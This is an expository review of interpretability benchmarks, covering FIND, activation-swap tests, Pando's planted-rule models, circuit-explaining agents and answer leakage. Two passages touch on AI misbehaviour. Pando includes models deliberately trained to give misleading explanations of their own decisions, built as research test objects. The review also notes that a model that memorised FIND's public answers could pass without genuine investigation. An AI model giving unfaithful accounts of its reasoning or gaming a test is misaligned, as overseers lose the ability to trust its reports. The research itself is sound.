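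In one of its OpenCode runs, Opus 5 wrote a program in the fourth episode to search for a model that fit its data. In the fifth, it added Gaussian elimination, a method for solving systems of equations, to check whether any other model fit equally well. It scored 100 on both exams. But the exams test predictions, so a perfect score doesn't show that the agent could explain the machine to someone else. Li and colleagues caution that a fitted model is not necessarily the machine's true design.

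### Effect on the rest of the network

A neuron's activation can track a concept without influencing what the network does. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested for influence by swapping activations between two inputs. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. To test a neuron, they would run the second prompt with that neuron's activation from the first. If the neuron carries the year that the network uses, the answer should change to 2001. If the answer is still 2024, the neuron may respond to years, but the network doesn't rely on it for this task.

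They applied this method to groups of neurons and to tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of a verb and naming capitals. On most tasks, swapping the neurons that GPT-4's explanations linked most confidently to the relevant concept worked about as well as swapping random neurons. Explanations about numbers did somewhat better.

The swaps worked far more often when the researchers instead chose neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of neurons by this measure, which is still hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80 percent of the effect. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, so even an accurate description of one neuron may explain little of the network's behavior.

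These results concern a small, old model and explanations from 2023, but the distinction still matters. A benchmark could test it with a program that contains two identical year detectors but uses the output of only one to compute its answer. The same description of what they respond to would fit both detectors, and no black-box query to either one could distinguish them. The interpreter would have to change each detector's output and see whether the program's answer changes.

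### What FIND's makers say it tests

Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that FIND does not evaluate whether an interpretation method produces useful insights about real models, which they call the ultimate test. They also note that FIND contains only black-box problems, although most interpretability research looks inside the network. They defend FIND by arguing that simple benchmarks with known answers have driven much of the progress in language models and might do the same for interpretability.

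The argument is reasonable, but a benchmark can drive progress only if researchers keep using it, and FIND's results still date from 2023. The claim that FIND tests necessary abilities also applies only to interpreters that work from inputs and outputs, as many automated methods do. A tool that reads a network's internal signals might help an auditor a great deal but be useless on FIND, whose string functions have no such signals.

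Schwettmann and colleagues planned to add problems in which the interpreter can examine the separate steps of a composition. It could then tell apart two string compositions that give the same output for every input, because it would see the intermediate string.

### Planted rules inside real language models

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses fine-tuning to put rules in the weights of a language model. It trains 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions according to randomly generated decision trees. Each input describes a case with ten named fields, and the tree uses one to four of them. For example, a model might answer yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

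The researchers also trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to cite irrelevant fields, and some to give no explanation. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from ten random inputs and the model's decisions on them, plus, in most cases, one other source of information. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 new inputs. The table shows the percentage of decisions it predicted correctly, with margins of error of about two points.

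| Additional information | Models without explanations | Truthful models | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching works backward from the decision and estimates how much each field contributed to it. It was the most helpful internal tool, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing added nothing reliable. Ordinary functions have no internal activity for these tools to analyze, so a suite of them could not have produced this finding.

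Zhong and colleagues also investigated why the tools differed, using five of the fields in a car-buying task. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56 percent of the variation in the relevance scores. The figure was about 2 percent or less for the methods based on sparse autoencoders, so those methods picked up little about which fields determined the decision.

Relevance patching might have less of an advantage if the interpreter could choose its queries. The interpreter could then find out which fields matter by a black-box method, changing one field at a time and checking whether the decision changed. Better reasoning about the same ten examples would also help. A simple program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the examples predicted 77.1 percent of decisions for the models without explanations, compared with 75.0 percent for GPT-5.1. The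 program had an advantage because it considered only decision trees, and the rule was a decision tree.

### Agents that explain circuits

A *circuit* is a set of network components that together carry out a task. After finding problems with using published human analyses as an answer key, Haklay and colleagues tried a measure that doesn't need one. They swapped the weights of two attention heads and recorded how much the network's predictions changed. If the heads do the same job, the predictions should hardly change.

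Functions in a suite like FIND are separate from one another, so a tester can't test whether two of them are interchangeable parts of a larger system. One study measured interchangeability among attention heads to check how well researchers had sorted them into groups with a shared function. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are more interchangeable with members of their own group than with other heads. For a GPT-2 circuit that identifies who receives something in a sentence, the published groups scored 0.21 and random groups −0.28. For a circuit that answers questions about colored objects, the published groups did better than random but scored only 0.02, so their heads were hardly more interchangeable with each other than with heads outside the group.

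Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, use circuits that were deliberately built into the models instead of relying on published analyses. Their 84 small transformers came from other researchers, who had built them from short programs, such as ones for counting or sorting, and then retrained them to make their weights more natural. The original programs reveal the role of each of the 163 components. The agent knows which components make up the circuit and has to explain what each one does. Its workflow, HyVE, has it observe a component, form a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the component.

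Gemini 3.1 Pro described the circuits' overall tasks best, with 83 percent of its descriptions correct, and was narrowly the best at describing components. Khan and colleagues then gave three of the agents a circuit that adds three numbers, taken from Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Human raters judged ten component descriptions from each agent.

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
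|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini went from first place to last. It often described a component as a cause of the answer when the component's activity matched the answer, but some of these components had little effect when the researchers intervened on them. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, because the test used a single circuit with ten components and the researchers worked out the reference answers themselves. But a suite of isolated functions could not have exposed this mistake, because it has no components that appear important without having an effect.

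Another comparison shows that an agent may be able to identify a network's task with little or no inspection of its internals. On 31 of the planted circuits, Claude Code without HyVE's fixed steps identified the overall task as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model, about 77 percent of the time. It intervened on a component in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it never loaded the network and inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs. Grading only its description of the task would not have revealed how it reached its answer.

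### Public answers and an old backbone

Reusing FIND also raises practical problems because its answers are public. They appear in the function files and in the preprint, which lists all 140 concepts used for the neurons and all 25 relations with their exceptions. A model that had learned these lists in training could identify a neuron's concept without an open search, by trying one typical word for each concept on the list. It could also test each relation on exactly the inputs with planted exceptions.

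The generator can replace the numeric and string functions, but not the neurons and relations. A tester can put a new concept into a neuron's prompt in seconds, but the three-choice test also needs suitable words for that concept, and people wrote the original word lists. New relations need new facts and exceptions. This work is modest and would be worth doing before testing a recent model.

The other problem is that the neurons and relations run on Vicuna-13B version 1.1, a model from 2023. Replacing it with a newer model would change the functions, so new scores would not be comparable with the 2023 ones. The "hiking" neuron, for example, responds weakly to many words about hiking because of how Vicuna handles them, and another model might give high outputs for the same words. Many commercial models would not work anyway, because the neuron scripts need the probabilities that the model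 assigns to "0" and "1".

Keeping Vicuna makes exact comparison possible, since its weights are public and Schwettmann and colleagues ran their tests on two consumer graphics cards. But it also keeps Vicuna's factual errors, which an interpreter may mistake for planted exceptions. Most of the numeric and string functions are self-contained Python files, so they don't depend on a backbone model. Some numeric functions use small trained networks, which come with the dataset.
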